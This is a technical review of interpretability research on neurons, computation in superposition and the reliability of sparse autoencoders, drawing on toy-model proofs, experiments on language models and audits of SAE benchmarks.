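Unlike directions in the residual stream, neurons avoid this ambiguity because their nonlinearity fixes the axes. In a ReLU layer, reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones, doesn't change what the network computes, but rotating the axes generally does. Neurons are therefore unique up to order and scale, so two researchers who study the same network will always find the same ones. This gives neurons an advantage over SAEs when researchers want to check each other's work.

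But this uniqueness comes from the network's design, so it isn't evidence that the features lie along the neurons' axes. Neurons in the toy models were just as unique when each mixed several features. Researchers still have to decide how to divide a neuron's activity into roles, as Tigges and colleagues did when they grouped similar subcircuits.

Retraining a network also does not necessarily produce the same neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starts and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across models. This matters little for explaining one model, but a catalog of that model's neurons would be of limited use for the next.

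## Whether trained networks compute more features than they have neurons

Everyone who studies a network finds the same neurons, but a list of them cannot give each feature its own entry if a layer computes more features than it has neurons. The theory of superposition shows only that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. The bounds of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for example, concern features that the activations already contain. A network also has to compute new features from old ones. This requires nonlinearities, and an MLP layer has them only in its neurons. When a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, researchers call this computation in superposition.

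### Many ANDs from a few neurons

One of the simplest features a network can compute is the AND of two others. For example, a detector for the phrase "blood pressure" should be on only if the previous word is "blood" and the current word is "pressure". If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, a single neuron can compute their AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. But with one neuron per pair, computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 inputs takes 499,500 neurons.

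In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few inputs are on at once. In their construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two inputs in its subset are on. To read the AND of a pair, a readout averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs.

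A layer with seven inputs and seven neurons can illustrate this. The subsets here are hand-picked so that every pair of inputs appears together in exactly two neurons:

| Neuron | Inputs | Value if 1 and 2 are on | Value if 1, 2 and 5 are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 | 2 |
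| G | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose inputs 1 and 2 are on. Their AND is read as the average of F and G, which is 1. The AND of 1 and 5 is read as the average of D and F, which is 0.5, and the AND of 3 and 4 as the average of C and E, which is 0. Of the 20 ANDs that are false, ten give 0.5 and ten give 0, so a threshold of 0.75 gets all 21 ANDs right. The same holds for any other pair of inputs, so the seven neurons compute 21 functions.

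The method fails when three inputs are on. If 1, 2 and 5 are on, the reading for the AND of 3 and 5, which is the average of C and D, is 1 even though input 3 is off. A true AND gave the same reading before, so no fixed threshold works in both cases.

Larger layers can tolerate more active inputs. In a layer of 10,000 neurons where each input connects to each neuron with a probability of 10%, two given inputs share about 100 neurons, and a third input connects to about ten of those. The readout for the pair's AND should be 0 unless both inputs are on, but it is about 0.1 when one of them and one unrelated input are on, and about 0.01 when two unrelated inputs are on. These errors do not depend on the number of inputs, so 10,000 neurons can compute the ANDs of all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs. More inputs only create more chances for some pair to have an unlucky set of connections, which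 adds a logarithmic factor.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of about (log d)⁸/ε² is enough for d inputs and an error below ε, provided that the number of inputs on at once has a fixed limit. If the inputs share dimensions, the width must grow roughly with the square root of d. The proof's estimate is much more conservative than the example. Shi and colleagues calculate that the eighth power of the logarithm (to base 2) is about 25 billion for a million inputs. For an error of 0.1, the formula then gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. The result shows how the required width grows but is of little use for layers of realistic size.

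Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable. A successful probe for an AND is therefore weak evidence that training built a detector for it, or that later layers use it.

### What it costs to choose the functions

If only a few features are active at once, a layer can store d' features in a number of dimensions proportional to log d'. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) counted the functions a network could represent to prove that computing features takes far more dimensions than storing them.

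A network with fixed parameters computes one function, so an architecture whose parameters take up B bits can compute at most 2^B functions. Suppose the architecture must be able to compute any list of d' ANDs, with each result at a specified output. Even one set of ANDs can be listed in d'! orders, and each order is a different function. Three ANDs have six orders, which require at least 3 bits, and d' ANDs require at least log₂(d'!) bits, or roughly d' log₂ d'.

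For a million ANDs, this comes to about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, the network needs 2.3 million weights, which fit in one square matrix between layers of about 1,520 neurons. By comparison, storing a million features takes about 20 dimensions, times a constant that depends on the accuracy. In general, the width must be at least proportional to √(d' log d') if the number of square matrices and the number of bits per weight are fixed. The bound still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a limited share of inputs.

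A layer with m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features, so the number of features can't grow faster than the number of weights. This limit rules out only the exponential savings that are possible for storage. It still allows a lot of superposition, since 1,520 neurons are far fewer than a million.

Hänni and colleagues' layer computes one fixed set of functions, all the pairs, and leaves the selection to the readouts, so it only seems to break this limit. In the example with 10,000 neurons, each readout has about 100 nonzero weights, or 50 million for all the pairs, and the neuron count does not include these weights. Adler and Shavit require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to share dimensions, so the network has to do the selecting itself.

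Adler and Shavit also designed a network whose width, about √d' log d', comes close to their limit. For inputs that take part in only a few ANDs, they assign a random set of neurons to each AND and route both of its inputs there. Hänni and colleagues instead assign a random set of neurons to each input and use the overlaps between sets to compute the ANDs. Both designs assume on-or-off features. The width required in Adler and Shavit's design also grows exponentially with the number of features active at once.

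### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. A few studies of trained networks are encouraging. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, who trained small networks to compute ANDs and found that the signs of the weights reflected the routing of inputs to shared neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a layer trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs with fewer neurons than pairs, and reported dense circuits, in which many neurons take part in each computation.

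The most disputed case is one of the small networks on which Braun and colleagues tested parameter decomposition in 2025. It had 50 neurons and was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and output zero for the rest. For those remaining functions, the average squared error on an active input is 1/6, because half the values are negative and correctly get zero, and the squares of the positive values average 1/3. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that it computed more than 50 functions.

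*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) reports another explanation. Braun and colleagues had given each input a random direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, and the network's output was the stream plus whatever the neurons added. Random directions are not exactly perpendicular. If the directions of two inputs have a dot product of 0.03, and the first input is 1 while all others are 0, the stream adds 0.03 to the output for the second, which should be 0. The neurons can lower the loss by subtracting this error, which is a separate task from computing 100 ReLUs.

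Bhagat and colleagues showed that training this network is equivalent to training a plain layer, without the stream, to produce

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the overlaps. They could then change M and leave everything else the same. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. With a random M, the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03.

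The trained network's advantage over the simple solution seems to depend on M itself, rather than on M having helped training find a solution that would also work without it. When the researchers continued training the network without M, its loss went straight back to that of the simple solution. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions that matter most in M. Weights that the researchers constructed from M alone also beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained network did, so the researchers have not fully explained how the network uses M.

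This also limits what the earlier test says about parameter decomposition, because the network was probably not an example of computation in superposition.

### Changing the loss

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which made M zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

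Raising errors to the fourth power gives large errors more weight than squaring them does. Suppose one network makes an error of 1 on half the functions and none on the rest, while another makes an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so the squared loss favors ignoring half the functions. The average fourth power is 0.5 for the first and 0.41 for the second, so that loss favors sharing.

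As expected, the network trained with the squared loss computed half the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best solution without sharing. The researchers got similar results with every exponent they tried above 2, starting with 2.5.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of how the network works. Each input activates a set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The input's weights are about 0.34 to the neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 to the others. The output weights approximately undo the input weights, so each output is high when most of its codeword is active. The outputs are systematically too small, which limits the false readings that overlapping codewords cause.

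To test this explanation, the researchers took the activations that one input produced and moved them to the codeword of another input. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the strongest output switched to the second input's. They also built networks with codewords they designed themselves and only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. When the codewords overlapped as little as possible, the best of these designs had a loss only 12% above the trained network's. When the overlap wasn't minimized, the loss was 67% to 90% higher.

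This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce computation in superposition, since the code accounts for most of the network's performance and the swap shows that the output depends on it. However, the training needed an unusual loss. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, features shared dimensions under the squared loss, so sharing neurons for computation may be harder to learn than sharing dimensions for storage. Language models train on a third loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct token. This loss becomes very large when that probability is close to zero, which might favor a rough answer for every feature over perfect answers for some, but the experiments on toy networks do not test this.

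### Evidence from language models

Two-word phrases are good candidates for computation in superposition, because there are so many of them and detecting each one means computing an AND of its two words. Hänni and colleagues cite *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the 2023 study of language models, as finding that small sets of neurons represent some phrases that no single neuron does. These sets resemble the codewords in the toy network. Chance is a less likely explanation for this result than for the success of an ordinary probe, because the proof about random layers uses a readout from every neuron, not from a small set.

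But the finding does not show that the layer computes more phrases than it has neurons, which would require counting the phrases. A few neurons could also represent a phrase through related properties, such as "medical term" and "something a doctor measures", which would be composition rather than superposition. The same study's neuron for French text does not settle the question either, because superposition theory also predicts that common and important features get their own neurons.

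In the toy network, each neuron helps to produce about 11 unrelated outputs, so it always adds a little to about ten wrong ones. If language models worked this way, a neuron's output should often carry several unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that this is rare, which is evidence against heavy sharing of this kind. However, their method looks for recognizable concepts, so it could miss many small contributions.

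Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If each neuron mixed many functions, one would expect a dictionary that separates them to give shorter explanations. But SAEs are imperfect, so the tie could also mean that they failed to separate the functions. The measurements by inneratom-ai do not settle the question either, because they count the neurons a model needs on each token, not the functions those neurons compute.

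Some researchers see indirect evidence in scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* offers an explanation based on the model's width, m. If the error from interference between features is proportional to 1/m, as their average squared overlap is, doubling the width should halve the part of the loss that depends on width. The losses of several families of open models approximately follow this pattern.

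The match is interesting, but it concerns storage rather than computation. Shi and colleagues point out that the fits apply to the model's last matrix, which contains no neurons. Wider models usually also have more neurons and weights, so the loss could fall for other reasons.

The number of facts a model stores also does not prove that its neurons compute in superposition. The linear memory that Barnfield and colleagues studied has no neurons, yet it can store far more associations than it has dimensions. A model may therefore store more facts than it has neurons even if each neuron has only one function.

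### The case for superposition only in the residual stream

In November 2026, Linsefors gave four reasons to expect superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained transformers near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

The first reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. If features overlap in the stream, a neuron receives some interference in its inputs. If the neurons also share functions, reading their results adds more interference, and the next layer starts from a noisier stream. The mathematics of Hänni and colleagues supports this concern, since errors in their deep networks can grow exponentially from layer to layer unless something removes them.

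Linsefors also argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. A hypothetical model with 32 layers, a stream of 4,000 dimensions and 16,000 neurons per layer would have 512,000 neurons, all writing to the same 4,000 dimensions. Even if every neuron computed just one feature, there would be 128 features for each dimension of the stream. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread makes the related point that, even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them would have to pass through the narrow stream, and some would be accidental effects that are useless or harmful to the model. Linsefors's argument shows why superposition in the stream is likely, but it does not exclude superposition in the neurons, because a model might benefit from computing more features than it has neurons.

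The third reason is that correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile. The theory supports Linsefors less on this point. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each layer of computation, which doubles the depth but lets a network of width m imitate a circuit of width m^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a width of 10,000, that is a hundred times as many features per layer for twice as many layers. The logarithmic factors could easily cancel this gain at realistic sizes, so whether correction is worthwhile in practice is an open question.

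There are also signs that language models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues mention an experiment on GPT-2 in which small changes to the activations hardly affected the output, though they call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a newer study, also by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, that found evidence of corrections for specific features in large language models. But such corrections would also benefit a model that superposes features only in its stream.

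The last reason is empirical. Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer live weight components than neurons in the MLP layers of their small language model. We would expect this if the model did not compute in superposition, but the result comes from a single model, and the count depends on the method finding the right components.

Linsefors's post had no comments at first, so the main replies come from other work. The toy network trained on the fourth power of its errors shows that the noise need not outweigh the benefit within one layer. That result does not address the argument about many layers, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim themselves ask whether it would hold in deeper networks. On the other side, if Cammarata is right about the car circuit in InceptionV1, the best-known example of superposition in a real network is not superposition after all.

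### What a decisive measurement would need

Part of the disagreement could be about how features are counted. A neuron computes two features if its positive activations represent one feature and its negative activations represent an unrelated one. A layer of such neurons would have twice as many features as neurons, yet each neuron would be easy to read. To show that trained networks share neurons among features as the toy networks do, a researcher would have to find clearly more than two features per neuron.

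For a layer of 10,000 neurons, one could choose 50,000 two-word phrases in advance and test each of them in three ways:

- A simple readout recovers the phrase from the neurons on new texts, including texts that contain only one of the two words, but fails on the layer's input.
- The same kind of readout does much worse on a layer with random weights.
- Replacing the neurons' pattern for one phrase with the pattern for another changes the model's later predictions to fit the second phrase.

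If well over 20,000 phrases passed and could be changed independently of one another, the layer would be computing in superposition. Without that independence, a few hundred general features could account for thousands of phrases. A lower number would be less informative, since the layer might compute thousands of features not on the list.

A second experiment would not need a complete list. Researchers could train several models that differ only in the number of neurons in their MLP layers, and measure the loss separately for many phrases that occur about equally often. If each phrase depends on its own neurons, narrower models should lose some phrases almost completely and keep others intact, like the toy network with the squared loss. If the phrases share neurons, the loss should rise a little for nearly all of them.

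## Whether recovered features are the ones the network uses

A direction can seem to have a clear meaning to the person labeling it even if the network doesn't use it, so any count of the network's features has to exclude such directions.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily a feature's top examples can mislead. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, which turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. For one of these numbers, the sentences that produced the highest values suggested a clear label within each of three collections, but the three labels were unrelated. Those from the question site Quora were questions about what a song means, those from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object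 out of a pocket or briefcase.

They then did the same with random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single numbers, 82% of the lists for random directions, and only 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Random directions looked no worse than single numbers, though the samples were small, with 25 to 33 lists of each kind.

Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's representation space, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they have in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction can show a different pattern in each collection.

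Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence that a direction is a feature. A labeling study needs texts from several sources and, for comparison, random directions from the same layer, which Cunningham and colleagues and later Goodfire included. The BERT result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons. The 768 numbers in BERT's representation don't come directly from a neuron's nonlinearity, so there was little reason to expect their axes to give more coherent examples than random directions.

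### Recovering known features

The most direct way to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is to build activations from known features and see whether it finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each activation vector a sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had as many latents as there were features, with about 20 active at once. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

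When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in language, all four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

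Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. But this test is hard because its features interfere strongly with each other. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features disturb any one reading by about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, while a feature's own value is around 1. Even with the correct directions, a simple linear reading would be above 1 for about 40 inactive features, twice the number of active ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the model used in many of these studies, a layer has 2,304 dimensions, and 100 active features with random directions would disturb a reading by only about 0.21. Recovery was also much better, at about 84%, in the artificial test by Tang and colleagues with 1,000 features. TopK's near-perfect result still shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, so the other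 three types of SAE missed features they could have found.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For a real model, Korznikov and colleagues instead measured how much an SAE's scores depend on training. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B alongside versions in which one part stayed random. In one version, the directions that the latents write never changed from their random starting values. In another, they could change, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In the last version, the encoder's vectors, which largely determine when a latent is active, stayed random. These are the results for one type of SAE:

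| | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept from five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The editing test copies latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Automatic descriptions of the latents were about equally accurate for the ordinary SAE (0.90) and the version with near-random directions (0.88). Guessing would score 0.5 on detection.

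Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, but they overstate their result when they write in their summary that random versions "match" trained ones. They use the best random version for each test, and no single random version matches the ordinary SAE on all of them.

A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 also leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature unrelated to its starting point, whereas random directions in that layer typically overlap by 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with an unrelated feature, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

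The encoder can still learn when the directions are fixed at random. Scores for descriptions and concept detection depend on when a latent is active, so a trained encoder can do well on both even with random directions. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. High scores on these tests are therefore some evidence that the encoder has learned something, but very little evidence that the directions are right.

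### Tests that tell them apart

Across two models and several layers, the ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 comparisons at detecting a concept from a single latent, and in 20 at causal editing. The editing test was uninformative at two of the three sites, where every version scored about 0.5.

Shi and colleagues describe two tests with clearer results. Makelov and colleagues changed a few SAE latents in GPT-2 to make the model complete a sentence as if it contained different names. An SAE with its directions fixed at random did much worse than trained ones. In the other test, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves, and used the latents to work out where the pieces were. The best SAEs scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights.

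Both tests have a definite right answer: the position on the board in one, and the effect of a specific change in the other. A description of a latent, by contrast, only has to fit the texts on which the latent is active.

### SAEs against linear probes

A plain linear probe scored 0.98 on the same chess boards. Probes also did better on language. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose four situations in which they expected latents to help: few labels, wrong labels, very unequal classes, and test data that differed from the training data. A classifier should have less to learn if the network's features are available as latents. But according to Shi and colleagues, classifiers built from latents did worse on average than logistic regression in all four situations. They did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods gave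 no consistent gain. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs initially seemed good at spotting poor datasets and misleading correlations, but simpler methods then achieved similar results.

Latents did no better at steering. On a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scored from 0 to 2, prompting the model scored 0.89, adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored 0.24, and using an SAE latent scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen later chose latents with supervision instead of using the benchmark's automatic labels. SAE steering then came close to a finetuning method but still scored below prompting, so much of the original shortfall came from choosing the wrong latents.

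Probes have an advantage in these comparisons because they can use any direction that fits the labels, whereas an SAE's latents are fixed before anyone chooses a concept to test. The results suggest that latents often don't match the concepts people ask about, even though probes found directions for those concepts.

### Latents that stay silent

A latent labeled "harmful requests" may respond only to some harmful requests, and reading the texts that activate it will not reveal this. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the latent. They didn't give the model a label, so a bad label couldn't be the reason a new text failed to activate the latent.

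Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In blind comparisons with the original texts, people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from texts that do activate it. They gave real examples the same rating 83% of the time, so the failures were not due to how the new texts were written.

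Tian and colleagues found that only 6% of the interpretable latents they tested had very low sensitivity, meaning that they rarely activated on text similar to their own examples. But the researchers had already excluded 79% of their original sample, because those latents activated too rarely or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of a general one.

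A latent can have the right direction and still fail to activate when its feature is present. In an artificial experiment that Shi and colleagues cite, an SAE had latents that closely matched 22 known features, but two of these latents never activated when their feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, up to 17 latents failed this way.

Zhang and Wang found that latents with the largest share of the activation are slightly harder to interpret than the rest. They gave a model a description of a latent and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly each activates that latent. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the dominant latents and 64.1% for the others, though the difference was not clear in two of the seven types of SAE.

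Near-duplicate latents are also easy to miss. In one SAE, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, but adding either one's direction had nearly the same effect on the model's output, including a similar increase in the score for the word "aim". Someone who read only the labels would count two features, although the network may use them as one feature in two contexts.

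### How reliable the benchmarks are

Researchers usually compare SAEs with a standard set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures and recommends dropping two:

- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether probes for other classes suffer less.
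- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which every doctor is a man. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin ran the first measure five times on the same SAE, removing 50 latents each time. The average score was 0.094, but two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 latents removed, scores on both measures fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the SAEs worse.

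The second measure also failed on artificial data. A perfect dictionary, with the exact directions and values of 4,096 known features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs that better matched the true features tended to score lower.

The most reliable measure of features tests how well a few latents detect concepts across 113 datasets, but it could barely distinguish SAEs that differed in one setting. In the artificial test, almost every SAE scored above 99% on a similar measure, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check automatic descriptions or causal editing against known features, because both need real language. On those same tests, SAEs with near-random directions did about as well as ordinary ones.

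### What dictionaries leave out

The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct is called the residual, or sometimes "dark matter". For SAEs with about 60 active latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance is approximately 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317), where n is the total number of latents. This gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. Extrapolating the formula, reaching 20% would take about 16 million latents, and no number of latents would bring the share below 18.6%, though that floor is not a proven limit.

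Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well a linear map can predict an SAE's error, the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, from the original activation. If an SAE's only fault were ignoring one dimension, its error would be the activation's component along that dimension, which a linear map could predict perfectly. Errors that arise when latents wrongly switch on or off are much harder to predict this way. Depending on the SAE, the linear map accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error. A second linear map accounted for 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

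In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains features that larger dictionaries would learn, and that much of the rest may be error introduced by the SAE. New SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the unpredictable part, compared with 54% when trained on the predictable part. Both parts affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size.

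The predictable part may also include a dense component, which is present on nearly every input and spread over many dimensions. SAEs reconstruct such a component poorly because they can use only a few latents per input. In an earlier study, Leo Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on normally distributed random data. Doubling the dictionary size reduced the error by only about 3%, whereas for GPT-2 activations it reduced the reducible part of the error by about a sixth. A noise-like component could therefore explain the floor, but nobody has isolated one in a language model.

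### Why the coverage figures differ

In an attribution graph, the replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that travels only through latents, without passing through the error nodes that represent what the latents miss. On an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a score of 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

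Much of this gain seems to come from shorter paths. A second score, for single steps rather than whole paths, was nearly the same for both methods, at 0.80 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 for per-layer ones. But the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones, because a cross-layer latent can write directly to several later layers. If each step independently avoided the error nodes with these probabilities, the share of paths avoiding them entirely would be 0.80^2.3, or about 0.60, for cross-layer transcoders and 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40, for per-layer ones, both close to the measured scores.

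These figures cannot be compared directly with the 65% of variance that dictionaries explained in Claude 3 Sonnet, or with the quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs. Explained variance depends on the size of the missing part of the activations, while the replacement score depends on how much influence passes through that part. The share of prompts depends on the researchers' own judgment of whether they learned something, which can differ from what the number of error nodes suggests, because researchers can find a graph with few error nodes too complicated to understand and can still find an important step in one with many.

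A small part of an activation can also matter more than the rest. In a 2026 study described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into two parts. One part, built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector, that other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder had this effect in 5% of trials. An SAE that reconstructed only the remainder would explain over 90% of the variance but miss most of what mattered for this task.

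### The evidence from use

The strongest argument for dictionaries is that changing some latents has the effects researchers would expect from their labels. One example is the swap of Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In another, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people's professions from data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, its accuracy for the worst-affected group was only 24%. A person then inspected the 67 latents in Pythia-70M that influenced the classifier and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

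Accuracy for the worst-affected group rose to 76%, while removing 55 random latents made no difference. In Gemma-2-2B, the same procedure raised this accuracy from 18% to 50%. The person had only the latents to judge from, with no corrected labels, so the latents' apparent meanings must have been broadly right. Spurious correlation removal is based on this experiment, but the experiment had its own control, so the failures of spurious correlation removal in Chanin's audit don't invalidate its result.

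Removing latents also worked better than removing neurons. When the researchers used balanced data to choose what to remove, accuracy in the two models was 63% and 57% after removing latents, compared with 42% and 6% after removing neurons. The removal methods differed slightly, so the comparison isn't exact. A classifier based on hand-picked keywords did better than the edited classifier on Gemma-2-2B but worse on Pythia-70M.

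A single latent can have a large effect too. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the researchers added a harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. The report does not say whether this also changed the model's behavior elsewhere.

Labels are much less useful for choosing between similar latents. In a small Anthropic test from May 2026, a model was given groups of three to five similar latents and had to pick the one in each group that would steer a prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.46 when given only the texts that activated each latent most. Adding the words and later latents that each one promoted improved the score to 0.36. A latent's connections therefore seem to be a better guide to its role than its examples are.

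The comparisons with probes also leave out discovery, because a probe can only detect a concept that someone has already named. The latent for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet was such a discovery, and even Nanda and colleagues credit SAEs with this strength. Features discovered this way still have to pass a causal test. In models trained on single-cell data, many latents matched entries in biological databases. But in data from experiments that suppressed 48 regulatory genes, the latents responded specifically to the expected targets for only three of them.

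### Problems with the method and with the idea

Many of these criticisms concern SAEs as a method. The artificial tests use features that are separable by construction, so an SAE's failure to find them isn't evidence that separable features don't exist. Absorption and near-duplicates aren't evidence of this either when one shared direction would have worked. Unreliable benchmarks make both good and poor scores for latents harder to trust.

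The residual, the part of an activation that the latents omit, is a more serious problem for the idea of separable features. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted their circuits, so part of the computation depends on the residual. If the residual is dense, a short list of active features cannot fully describe an activation. But dense information can still be readable. For example, a model could represent a word's position in the text on every input, and a single readout could recover it.

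The idea that a model's computation has separable parts would be seriously weakened if much of the model's behavior depended on something that dictionaries, neurons and weight components all failed to separate. Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so those tokens are a good place to test this. If neurons or weight components explain the model's predictions there, the problem is with SAEs. If every method fails on those tokens, the case that some of the computation has no separable parts becomes much stronger.
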